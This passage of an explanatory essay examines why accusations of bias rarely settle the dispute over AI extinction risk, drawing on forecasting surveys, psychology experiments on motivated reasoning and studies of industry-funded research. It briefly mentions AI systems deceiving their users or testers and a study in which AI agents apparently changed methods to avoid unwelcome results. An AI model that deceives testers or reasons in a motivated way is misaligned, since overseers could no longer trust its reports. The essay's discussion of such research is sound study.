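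Learning the result didn't change estimates of the danger much. The forecasters' median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the earlier study, experts had also started at 0.3% and said they would raise their estimate to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test. AI had done so before the later forecasters answered, yet their initial median was still 0.3%. The two studies surveyed different people, and some of the later forecasters may not have heard about the test, but this is a reason to be careful with what people say they would believe if AI improved.

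### What faster progress implies for danger

That caution also applies to the best figures on how speed affects risk. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked the panel in mid-2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that would kill over 10% of humanity within a five-year span. The median expert said 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt.

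Going from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds by 5.4, a large change, but less than a third of the distance on the log-odds scale from the skeptic's 0.1% to the concerned person's 20%. Most people would also move less than that, because few were certain of slow progress to begin with. Suppose someone gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, then raised the chance of rapid progress to 60% after the surprises of 2025 and 2026. By the panel's figures, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. That about doubles the odds, while getting from the skeptic's estimate to the concerned person's takes about eight doublings.

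The panel's figure for rapid progress can't replace the invented 20% and 60%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked what share of panelists would choose the word "rapid" in 2030, and that a forecast of that share isn't a probability that rapid progress will happen.

How much a skeptic should revise their risk estimate depends on why it was low. Skeptics who expected dangerous AI only after 2100 should revise a lot if it is coming sooner, because some of the risk they had assigned to later centuries now belongs in this one. But a skeptic who thinks that even very capable AI will be easy to control can accept that all their benchmark forecasts were wrong and still keep an estimate of 0.1%.

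## Why do accusations of bias rarely settle the dispute?

In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the growing fear that AI could harm people. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Amodei later called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI model helps build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that the industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit.

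People concerned about AI risk were also accusing Amodei's company, Anthropic. On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risk, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers wrote that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and had "lobbied for self-serving regulation." Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week and that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

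Sacks and the coalition both say that Anthropic wants rules that serve its own interests. But Sacks thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated and the Center for AI Safety thinks it is grave, so someone who accepts the accusation still doesn't know which of them is right about the danger.

### Biased, dishonest or reckless

People often treat accusations of bias, dishonesty and bad behavior as the same accusation. If Amodei is biased, he sincerely believes AI is dangerous, but for poor reasons. If he is dishonest, he believes it less than he says. If he is behaving badly, he could still be right about the danger, which would make his behavior worse.

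The November statement's signers object that Anthropic is racing to build what it warns about, but they don't commit themselves to any estimate of the risk. This is probably why Soares, who thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone, could sign alongside Guillaume Verdon (known online as Beff Jezos), an entrepreneur who wants faster AI development.

The charge of regulatory capture is mainly about motive. A law could keep out Anthropic's rivals and also prevent a catastrophe, or it could be bad even if the risk of catastrophe were 20%.

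Some critics accuse the same person of both lying and self-deception. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown with an essay, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). The title suggests that Amodei planned for the slowdown to fail, and so was lying when he called for it. But the subtitle refers to "civilized self-deception," and someone who had deceived himself would sincerely want the slowdown to work.

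Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three commercial motives that critics have suggested for AI companies' warnings about extinction: to advertise their products, to distract people from problems like plagiarism and water use, or to persuade governments to trust only a few big firms to build AI. He replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, over half of the respondents, who were mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. He also says that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

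These are good replies to the charge of dishonesty, since people who held a belief before they profited from it probably still hold it. But the replies don't show that the belief is correct. A company could also be sincere about the danger yet choose to talk about it when that helps the business.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set aside who was making the argument and asked whether talk of extinction has the effects that critics describe, such as distracting people from other problems. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, so a skeptic could accuse them of bias,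 but it would be more useful to check whether they are right about the investment. Even if talk of extinction does distract people, that has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

### A bias for every opinion

Alexander (2019) gives four objections to bias arguments in *Caution On Bias Arguments*. The first is that anyone can find a bias behind any opinion. A liberal could dismiss his views because he is a well-off straight white man, and a conservative because he is a college-educated atheist Jewish psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. People who support moon colonies could be accused of having seen too much science fiction, and people who oppose them of having an innate preference for forests.

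Critics can also make up biases as they go along. If someone attributes support for regulating tech companies to "anti-tech populism," it isn't clear whether they have found a cause of that opinion or just given it an insulting name. The labels "doomerism" and "techno-optimism" can create the same uncertainty.

An accusation of bias is very weak evidence of error if it can be made against almost everyone. Suppose a determined critic can find a plausible bias behind 98% of mistaken opinions and 95% of correct ones. By Bayes' rule, finding such a bias multiplies the odds that an opinion is mistaken by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03.

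The biases on the two sides need not cancel out. One side's could be far stronger, just as one side can be clearly right in a dispute where both have arguments. But a critic would have to measure the biases to show this, and measuring biases is much harder than naming them.

### Other people's biases

Alexander also objects that people are very sensitive to biases against their own side but think biases in its favor don't matter. He cites a study in which pro-Israel and pro-Palestine viewers of the same video each thought it favored the other side.

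In the classic experiment of this type, from 1985, the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed 144 Stanford students American television news about the 1982 massacre in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought that 57% of the references to Israel were unfavorable and 16% were favorable. Pro-Arab students, who had watched the same broadcasts, thought that 26% were unfavorable and 42% were favorable. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. Each group could sincerely have accused the broadcasters of bias, and at least one group would have been wrong about what was in the program.

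People also see bias in others more easily than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the "bias blind spot" in 2002. In one of their experiments, students compared themselves with their peers on various personal qualities, and most rated themselves better than average. After the researchers explained that people tend to do this, only 24% of the students who had done it accepted that the bias had affected their ratings. Of the rest, 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest.

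Some of those students may really have been better than average. Likewise, a person who claims to be less biased than others could be right. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested this in 2012 by giving students standard problems from bias research and asking how prone they and others were to the errors. The 482 students in their first study generally thought that other people were more prone to them. But students without this blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors. Those with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, larger blind spots, perhaps because they assumed that people who do well on tests in general would do well on these problems too.

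None of these experiments was about AI. Still, both camps include many intelligent people who know the research on bias, and neither camp can treat that as evidence that it is less biased than the other.

Learning about biases may even make things worse if people apply what they learn only to those they disagree with. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% sure, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should apply this to herself too, but she was delighted and said she would use it all the time.

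Yudkowsky worries that someone who has learned about overconfidence, confirmation bias and motivated reasoning can find a fault in every unwelcome argument. He calls such a reply a "fully general counterargument" because it works equally well against true and false claims. He cites research by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge on how people judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action. People tried harder to refute arguments they disliked, especially if they knew a lot about politics, which gave them more material for counterarguments.

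### The people with the most at stake

The people most affected by an issue often know the most about it, so it is hard to know whether to trust them more or less. Alexander describes several pairs of people and asks which person in each pair is more biased. A teacher has more to lose from a cut in teachers' pay than a plumber does, so perhaps we should listen to the plumber. But if King Edward and a Jew are debating whether to expel the Jews from England, it would be terrible to dismiss the Jew as the biased one. If a scientist and a tobacco executive debate whether cigarettes are dangerous, most of us would discount what the executive says.

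Alexander can't find a principle that explains all of these cases. He suspects people choose whichever rule suits them, claiming special insight when their own side is affected and impartiality when it isn't.

One of his commenters pointed out that some of these debates are about what to do and others are about facts. The harm to the Jews is itself a reason not to expel them, but the executive's lost profits are no reason to think that cigarettes are safe. An estimate of AI risk is a claim about facts, so a personal stake in it should add to someone's credibility only if it comes with knowledge.

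At AI companies, the people with inside knowledge usually also have a possible motive for bias. If an engineer resigns with a warning, someone concerned about AI risk can credit the engineer's inside knowledge, and if a colleague stays and says that everything is fine, the same person can blame the salary. A skeptic can call the engineer who left an attention-seeker and the one who stayed an expert. Nobody is without a stake in the answer, because extinction would affect everyone, though some people stand to gain or lose much more money than others.

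### Nothing to do with the charge

Alexander's last objection is that an accusation of bias gives the accused no useful way to respond. He imagines being asked whether he holds an opinion only because he grew up among liberal Jews. When he examines the opinion, it still seems right, and he can't tell from examining it where it came from. He could drop it anyway, keep it and feel guilty, or reply that the other person's views come from growing up among conservative Gentiles.

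People accused of bias usually already know about its possible source. People who work in AI safety and people who build AI both know where their salaries come from, and they may have already allowed for the effect on their judgment.

Another commenter suggested that accusers could make the charge more useful by saying what the bias might have caused the person to miss and where to find it. An engineer can't do much about the charge that a salary has blinded them, but they can read about a safety test that their employer never discusses if someone points it out.

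Alexander makes exceptions to his objections, such as for biases that someone has measured, and he encourages people to look for biases in themselves. Bengio addressed his letter of October 2026 to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work," but he accused only himself of motivated reasoning. He wrote that he used to tell himself that any catastrophic risks were remote, and that others would find a solution in time. The letter clearly implies that readers at AI companies may be telling themselves the same thing, but it is easier for them to check whether that is true than to check the accusation "you are biased."

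### Where a belief comes from

Beliefs with strange origins can be true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves, and the daydream isn't evidence against it. Judging a claim true or false by its origin instead of the evidence for it is called the genetic fallacy.

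C. S. Lewis described a version of this, which he called Bulverism, in an essay from the 1940s. A Bulverist assumes that opponents are wrong and explains how they came to be wrong, without refuting them. Lewis named the method after Ezekiel Bulver, a character he invented, who at the age of five heard his father insist that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer that he only said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he could win arguments without ever refuting anyone.

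Lewis compared accusations of bias to a dispute about a bank balance. Suppose he has done his accounts and thinks he has plenty of money, but you suspect wishful thinking. To find out whether you're right, you have to do the sum yourself rather than study his psychology. If his arithmetic is wrong, you can then ask why he made the mistake. By this standard, skeptics need to show that the risk is low before they say that concerned people long for the apocalypse, and concerned people need to show that it is high before they say that skeptics lack imagination.

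A belief's origins can matter even before anyone checks it, though. If you learn that Lewis did his accounts while drunk, you should be less confident in the balance. Philosophers have tried to work out when a belief's causes should lower our confidence in it.

In a well-known example, G. A. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected. Cohen had gone to Oxford, and he suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. Should this have made him doubt the distinction?

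Roger White's 2010 paper "You Just Believe That Because…" argued that such discoveries about where a belief came from are less damaging than they seem. Much of the unease comes from the fact that equally able people disagree, and Cohen already knew that. Similarly, the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project already knew that well-informed people disagreed with them, so learning that those people had first heard about AI risk from friends might not add much.

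In her 2018 paper "Irrelevant Influences," Katia Vavova argued that people have to revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means that the reason can't rely on the belief in dispute. Lacking independent proof that you are reliable isn't enough, because nobody has such proof for all of their beliefs at once. For example, you can't check your senses without using them. So learning that you took a drug that makes most people bad at arithmetic is a reason to doubt your sums, but learning that your upbringing shaped your opinions isn't yet a reason to give them up.

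If we combine these ideas, learning where a belief came from should lower someone's confidence in it when:

1. The influence really did shape the belief, and isn't just something that could have.
2. It would have led to the belief about as easily if the belief were false.
3. The evidence for this doesn't depend on assuming that the belief is false.
4. The person has no other support for the belief that the influence didn't affect.

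Many accusations about AI risk fail at least one of these conditions. Nobody has checked whether science fiction persuaded a particular person to worry, and that person may have read arguments since. Hanson's theory about favoring our own kind assumes that AIs won't be unusually dangerous, which is the point in dispute. People who say that skeptics can't picture an unprecedented disaster often assume that one is coming.

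An accusation that meets all four conditions still doesn't show that the belief is false. It removes the support for the belief and, as in the log-odds model, moves a person back toward what they would have thought without that support.

### People who can't check the sum

Most people can't judge whether current training methods will give AI systems dangerous goals, so they can't follow Lewis's advice to do the sum themselves. Experts who can follow the arguments disagree enormously. The best case for bias arguments is that non-experts have to decide which experts to believe, and the experts' motives are evidence about whom to trust.

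In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things a novice can use to choose between experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree, their qualifications, evidence of their interests and biases, and their track records. With AI risk, a layperson has trouble following the arguments, other experts are divided, both camps have well-qualified members, and the track records are about AI progress rather than risk. Interests and biases therefore get more weight than they usually would.

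Under Bayes' rule, a warning is good evidence of danger only if the person giving it would have been much less likely to do so were there no danger. In an invented example, a layperson starts by putting the probability of danger at 1%.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Effect on the odds | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no stake | 60% | 15% | × 4 | 3.9% |
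| Someone paid to warn | 95% | 76% | × 1.25 | 1.2% |
| Someone paid to reassure | 20% | 2% | × 10 | 9.2% |

The layperson is right to give little weight to a warning from someone who would probably have given it even if AI were safe. Likewise, if the person paid to reassure them says that AI is safe, they should lower their odds of danger by only about 18%.

But the layperson has to know which row applies. Amodei has a financial incentive to warn if his warnings help Anthropic by bringing in rules that hurt its rivals, as Sacks suggests, but to reassure if they threaten a business worth trillions of dollars. Switching between these rows changes the effect of his warning by a factor of eight, which is three of the eight doublings between the concerned person and the skeptic. Anyone who accuses him of regulatory capture assumes that the warnings help Anthropic, and a layperson who can't follow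 the technical arguments may not be able to follow the economics of AI regulation either.

It is easier to judge whether financial interest explains some people's views. Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton said he was leaving Google mainly so that he could criticize it freely. It is hard to see how a salary would explain his warnings, though he could still be wrong for other reasons.

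This defense of bias arguments also applies less to the people who use them most. Yudkowsky, Hanson and the participants in the 2023 project can follow the arguments about AI and check them directly, so they learn less from each other's motives than a newspaper reader does.

### What people disagree about on podcasts

If bias were central to the dispute, we might expect people to mention it often when they explain their views. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyzed what guests said about AI in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released from 2018 to March 2026. They used AI models to break each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and the claims supporting it. Two doctoral students checked 200 of these arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

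The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests, most of whom had never debated each other. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. For those pairs, the researchers used the models to look for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the two guests resolved all the others.

| Type of claim | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
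|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the present or past | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Claims about causes and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements, far more than their share of what the guests said. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but their forecasts differ. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually enough for people to add safeguards along the way, and that good AI systems could be used against rogue ones. Yampolskiy thinks AI systems will keep modifying themselves, and that humanity won't get a second chance after a catastrophic failure.

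The appendix groups 216 arguments about existential risk by how they work, and only about ten of them, or 5%, are accusations of bias. Six are accusations from the concerned side of complacency, denial or motivated reasoning about the danger. Four are from the skeptical side: two that fiction and culture make people fear AI, one that predictions of doom are like a new religion, and one that prominent men in science feel threatened by anything smarter than they are. These are 5% of the concerned arguments and 4% of the skeptical ones, so neither side made such accusations noticeably more often. A few other skeptical arguments are about the harm that fear does, such as bad regulation.

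The podcast may understate how often people make these accusations. Guests have hours to explain themselves to a friendly host, and their opponents aren't present. The researchers also summarized only what guests said about AI and its effects, which could have left out remarks about other people's motives. Accusations might be much more common in social media posts.

The study also can't show whether the guests were biased. Koçak and colleagues analyzed the reasons people gave, which may not be the reasons they believe what they do. They found that guests from industry were less likely than academics to be pessimistic about AI's effects in general. Money, knowledge, and who chooses to work in the industry could each explain this difference.

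Proving that an opponent is biased doesn't answer the opponent's argument. Even if someone proved that working for an AI company had shaped LeCun's opinions, Yampolskiy would still need to explain why good AI systems couldn't stop the bad ones. LeCun would still need to explain what happens if the first serious failure kills everyone, even if someone proved that Yampolskiy enjoys being a prophet of doom.

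## What evidence would make a bias argument informative?

In *Caution On Bias Arguments*, Alexander objects to most bias arguments but accepts a few. He says it is fair to point out a bias that would surprise the other person, for example that a drug's maker ran the study showing the drug works. It is also fair if the accuser can measure the bias or name a less biased source to trust instead. He also makes exceptions for private conversations between people who trust each other, and for people examining themselves.

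Most of what the two camps say about each other isn't informative, because it surprises nobody. But someone who had read only the headline result of the Harvard event would learn something from hearing that its main speaker co-wrote the evaluation. Less biased sources are hard to find, since even academics have funders.

The remaining kind of evidence is measurement. Alexander's example is a finding that 90% of social scientists are registered Democrats. A figure like this shows how many people a bias could affect, but not how far it shifts their conclusions. Researchers in a few other fields have tried to measure that shift.

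### Who paid for the trial?

The best evidence on industry funding comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies had favorable results 1.27 times as often and favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

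Standard checks for flawed methods didn't explain the difference. Industry-funded studies did about as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). A doctor who followed C. S. Lewis's advice to check the sum before asking about motives would often have found nothing wrong with these studies' methods. Knowing who paid was useful because it provided information that the methods didn't.

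A gap like this could still have an innocent cause, since companies might fund trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs that had different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three that had other funding. Overall, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same competitors without its maker's money.

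Most of this effect arose because sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. So a reader of these trials knows the direction of the bias, its rough size, its main cause and something that reduces it.

Measuring a bias can also produce surprises. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers animal experiments on statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. The drugs looked more effective in the studies without industry money, so a critic who assumed that industry money had inflated the measurements would have been wrong. Conclusions favored the statin in 18 of 19 industry-funded studies, compared with 21 of 28 others, but that difference could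 be due to chance.

Nobody has comparable evidence about AI risk. Oostrom could compare the same two molecules. We can use surveys to compare AI researchers in industry with those in academia, but the two groups are different people who chose different jobs.

To test for bias, an AI company and an outside safety organization could run the same safety test on the same system many times and publish every result. Otherwise, the company might withhold a test that its system failed, and the safety organization might not write up a test in which the system behaved well. Comparing the results would show whether either one skews them, but not whether anyone's estimate of extinction risk is too high or too low.

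### The same study with the opposite result

Political psychologists have studied a dispute that looks a lot like the one over AI, in which each side thinks the other is biased. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, asked 951 visitors to a website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Supporters of each party thought the other party's supporters were much more biased than their own.

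To find out who was right, they pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Many were modeled on a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read invented studies of whether it deters murder. The invented studies came in two versions, with identical methods and opposite results. On average, people on both sides thought the methods were better when they liked the result.

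Ditto and colleagues measured the effect as a correlation, where 0 means that people's politics made no difference to their ratings. The averages for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were not meaningfully different. Either figure corresponds to a moderate difference, about half a standard deviation, between ratings of welcome and unwelcome information. On this evidence, the two parties were about equally biased, although each thought the other was much more biased.

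Baron and Jost disputed this in *False Equivalence*, published alongside the journal version in 2019. They argued that researchers had chosen the topics for other purposes, in ways that hid differences between liberals and conservatives. They also said the effect isn't an irrational bias, because it makes sense to judge new information partly by what you already believe.

Their second objection matters a lot for AI. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a certain type of AI system is dangerous, and thinks a new study of it has an even chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one gets it half the time. By Bayes' rule, the reader should be 62% sure the study is sound if it finds danger, but only 26% sure if it finds safety. The reader will therefore rate identical methods very differently depending on the result, even without any motive to protect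 a belief.

In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto (2019) replied for the group that Bayes' rule doesn't determine how to judge the strength of new evidence. Independent standards exist for judging it, and people who accepted only studies that agreed with them could never discover that they were wrong. For this reason, the group had left out experiments that measured only people's general opinions after reading a study.

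This answer is good when the description contains everything a reader needs to judge the methods. It is weaker when a study could have flaws the description omits, as most real studies could. So these experiments show that people apply a double standard, but some of it may come from honest inference.

Experts, too, judge research partly by its conclusions. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes an experiment in which psychologists reviewed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. Left-leaning reviewers rated it better when it concluded that the activists had higher well-being than other students. In another experiment, Norwegian researchers thought a study was better designed when its conclusion suited left-liberal views.

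Nobody seems to have run a test like this on people's views of AI risk, but it would be cheap to run. Researchers could describe an experiment on whether safety training stops an AI system from deceiving its users, with one version in which the deception disappears and another in which it persists. Concerned people and skeptics would each read a randomly chosen version and rate the experiment's methods. Some people from each camp would instead rate the methods before seeing any result. Their ratings would show whether the others had judged the methods too generously when they liked the result or too harshly when they didn't.

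To deal with Baron and Jost's objection, the researchers would also ask everyone beforehand how likely each result was. They could then compare concerned people and skeptics who had given the same estimates. If the two groups still rated the study differently, prior beliefs about the result couldn't easily explain the difference.

If both camps favored welcome results equally, neither could use the test against the other. If only one camp favored them, its opponents would have much better evidence than a list of biases, but they still couldn't convert the difference in ratings into a correction in log-odds.

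### The same data in different hands

Researchers can also bias a study while conducting it. Borjas and Breznau used an experiment in which 158 researchers, in 71 teams, used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. The researchers had already said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. Their teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

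The raw averages were all close to zero, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines and some other factors, the gap grew to 0.085, equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of the estimates to the 63rd. Five analysis choices, such as which countries to include, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. But only nine teams were anti-immigration, and Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory.

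Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) challenge this result in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*. They argue that a coding error effectively excluded four teams whose estimates contradicted the hypothesis. When they put those teams back, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Whether the effect appears also depends on how researchers choose to analyze the data. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three, all closely based on the original. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions and, using a looser standard of significance, found an effect in 88%.

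Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, call the claim of a coding error "simply false." In another version of this reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) suggest that something other than checking robustness may be biasing Auspurg and Brüderl's work, because the two have re-examined more than ten studies and never found one to be robust.

This accusation of bias is better than most because readers can check the count behind it. But people tend to re-examine studies they already suspect, so a long run of failures could also mean that Auspurg and Brüderl are good at spotting flawed studies. The count also has no bearing on whether the analysis dropped four teams, which anyone with the data can find out. Until someone does, the study is weak evidence that ideology changes what researchers find.

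The design would still suit AI. Concerned and skeptical researchers could receive the same records of an AI system's behavior, say how worried they are about AI, and then estimate how often the system tried to deceive people. Whoever runs the study should also log every analysis the teams try, which Borjas and Breznau couldn't do.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, ran a similar study with AI systems as the analysts. Yang gave four systems identical medical data, labeled as data on alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed exposure, and asked whether the exposure caused a type of cancer. The systems said yes most often for alcohol, which they had already considered a likely cause, and least often for vaccination.

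Prior beliefs alone could explain that. Yang therefore also looked at how the systems had worked, on the theory that a motivated reasoner searches harder after an unwelcome result and changes methods to get rid of it. Some of the systems appeared to do this, though Yang calls the evidence only suggestive. The study can't show how people reason about AI risk, but the same approach would work on people if someone recorded their steps.

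### Which news do people believe?

A test for motivated reasoning must first establish which answer people want, and this is easy to get wrong. A commenter on the blog post about Borjas and Breznau pointed out that some libertarians favor immigration because they hope it will reduce support for social programs. People worried about AI might want to hear that it is dangerous, because that would prove them right, or that it is safe, because they fear being killed by it.

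In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) separates motives from prior beliefs. Participants first guess the answer to a factual question, such as one about crime or climate change. Their guess should be their median, the number they think the answer is equally likely to be above or below. They then get a message saying that the answer is above or below their guess. The message comes from either a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies, and participants judge how likely the source is to be truthful.

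| | Truthful source | Lying source |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is above your guess (50%) | "Above" | "Below" |
| Answer is below your guess (50%) | "Below" | "Above" |

As far as the participant can tell, each source will therefore say "above" half the time and "below" half the time, so neither message is evidence about which source sent it. Someone who started out thinking the two sources were equally likely should still say 50%, whatever they believe about the topic. A person who trusts one message more than the other must be reacting to something else, such as which answer they would prefer. Thaler found evidence of politically motivated reasoning on seven topics, including immigration, climate change and gun laws.

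Researchers could also run this test on judgments about AI, although no example seems to have been published. The test needs questions with known answers, so they couldn't ask about the probability of extinction. They could ask how often a particular AI system deceived its testers, or what share of AI researchers gave extinction at least a 10% chance. A higher answer to either question is more alarming.

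If concerned people trusted messages that said "above" more than messages that said "below," this would support the skeptics' claim that they are attached to their fears. The opposite result would count against that claim. Because the test compares each person with the correct answer of 50% rather than with the other camp, it could also reveal a bias that both camps share, which the gap between their estimates can't.

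The result could also be expressed as a change in odds and compared with the gap between the concerned person and the skeptic. Someone who says 60% when the right answer is 50% has multiplied the odds by 1.5. About fourteen such errors, all in the same direction, would produce the factor of 250 that separates the two people's odds. But nobody knows how many pieces of news have shaped a person's estimate, or whether that person would make the same error each time.

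The method depends on people giving their true median. Suppose someone gives a guess below their median and thinks there is a 70% chance that the answer is higher. If the source tells them the answer is above their guess, they should be 70% sure that the source is truthful, and their reasoning will look motivated even though it is correct. Researchers could catch some of these cases by asking people whether they think the answer is as likely to be above their guess as below it.

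The test also wouldn't detect biases unrelated to motives. A skeptic who can't imagine an unprecedented disaster could pass it, as could a concerned person swayed by films about robots. Researchers should test experts as well as the public. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), a study of how people judge news, found more motivated reasoning on more complex topics. People with higher cognitive ability judged news better overall, but showed more motivated reasoning on some topics.

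### Checking your own estimate

People can look for bias in themselves without waiting for these experiments. Alexander thinks this works better than accusing others, because people know more about their own history and have less reason to invent faults in themselves. They can also try to correct for any bias they find. He suspects that he is biased against communism because many of the communists he met were nasty and tried to hurt him, so he reads more communist books and looks for good communist arguments.

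Knowing about a bias isn't always enough to correct it, though. The cognitive scientists Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) reviewed remedies for biases that could affect decisions about AI. In a study of operations managers, reading a definition and an example was enough to reduce biases caused by judging from typical cases. But awareness doesn't prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number you hear. It also did little to help people in earlier studies who misjudged causes of death or exponential growth.

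More thorough training can partly correct overconfidence. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 98% sure contains the right answer, the range may contain it only about 68% of the time. In one experiment, people who received feedback on their past errors and an explanation of overconfidence gave better answers afterward, but these were still far from accurate. Such training also requires questions with known answers, so it can't directly correct anyone's estimate of AI risk.

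Davies and Roy-Stang found better evidence for a technique called considering the opposite. People who came up with several reasons why an anchor was irrelevant to the right answer were less influenced by it. For AI risk, the concerned person would write down the best reasons why 20% could be too high, and the skeptic would write down the best reasons why 0.1% could be too low.

Listing reasons in only one direction could overcorrect, because spelling out how an outcome could happen makes it seem more likely even when the reasons are weak. It is safer to write a list for each direction and spend the same time on both. Most of the studies that Davies and Roy-Stang cite weren't about AI, and they propose new experiments to test whether the remedies work for judgments of AI risk.

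People can also write down in advance what would change their minds. In laboratory studies, people who could look back at a list of their earlier reasoning showed less hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the outcome all along. Registering drug trials in advance seems to have worked in a related way, by leaving sponsors less freedom to decide afterwards which results counted.

A person's estimates before and after the evidence have to be consistent. Suppose the concerned person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI systems will pass a demanding set of outside safety tests by 2030, and says this would lower their estimate from 20% to 10%. If the systems don't pass, the estimate has to rise to about 24%, because the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal today's 20%. Someone who plans to stay at 20% if the systems don't pass hasn't fully worked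 out what the tests would show. Such questions are also worth more than ten minutes of thought, since thinking longer reversed some answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project.

Talking to other people may also help. In a replication of the Linda experiment, 58% of participants made the error. Small payments for correct answers reduced this to 33%. The error rate was 34% among people who could consult one other participant and 17% among those who could consult two. Unlike the Linda problem, AI risk has no right answer that people recognize once somebody explains it, but a friend can still notice a contradiction or a missing argument. Alexander says he would take a suggestion of bias seriously in this kind of conversation.

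The quickest check is to answer in two formats, since switching from percentages to odds changed the public's answers drastically. You could give a percentage today, and next week fill in the X in "1 in X" without looking at your first answer. If you say 5% and then 1 in 1,000, your odds have changed by a factor of about 53, which is nearly six of the eight doublings between the concerned person and the skeptic. The midpoint of your two answers in log-odds is about 0.7%, but you have no particular reason to trust it more than either answer. Since rewording the question can move your odds by a factor of 53, you have reason to be careful about blaming someone else's bias for a smaller disagreement.
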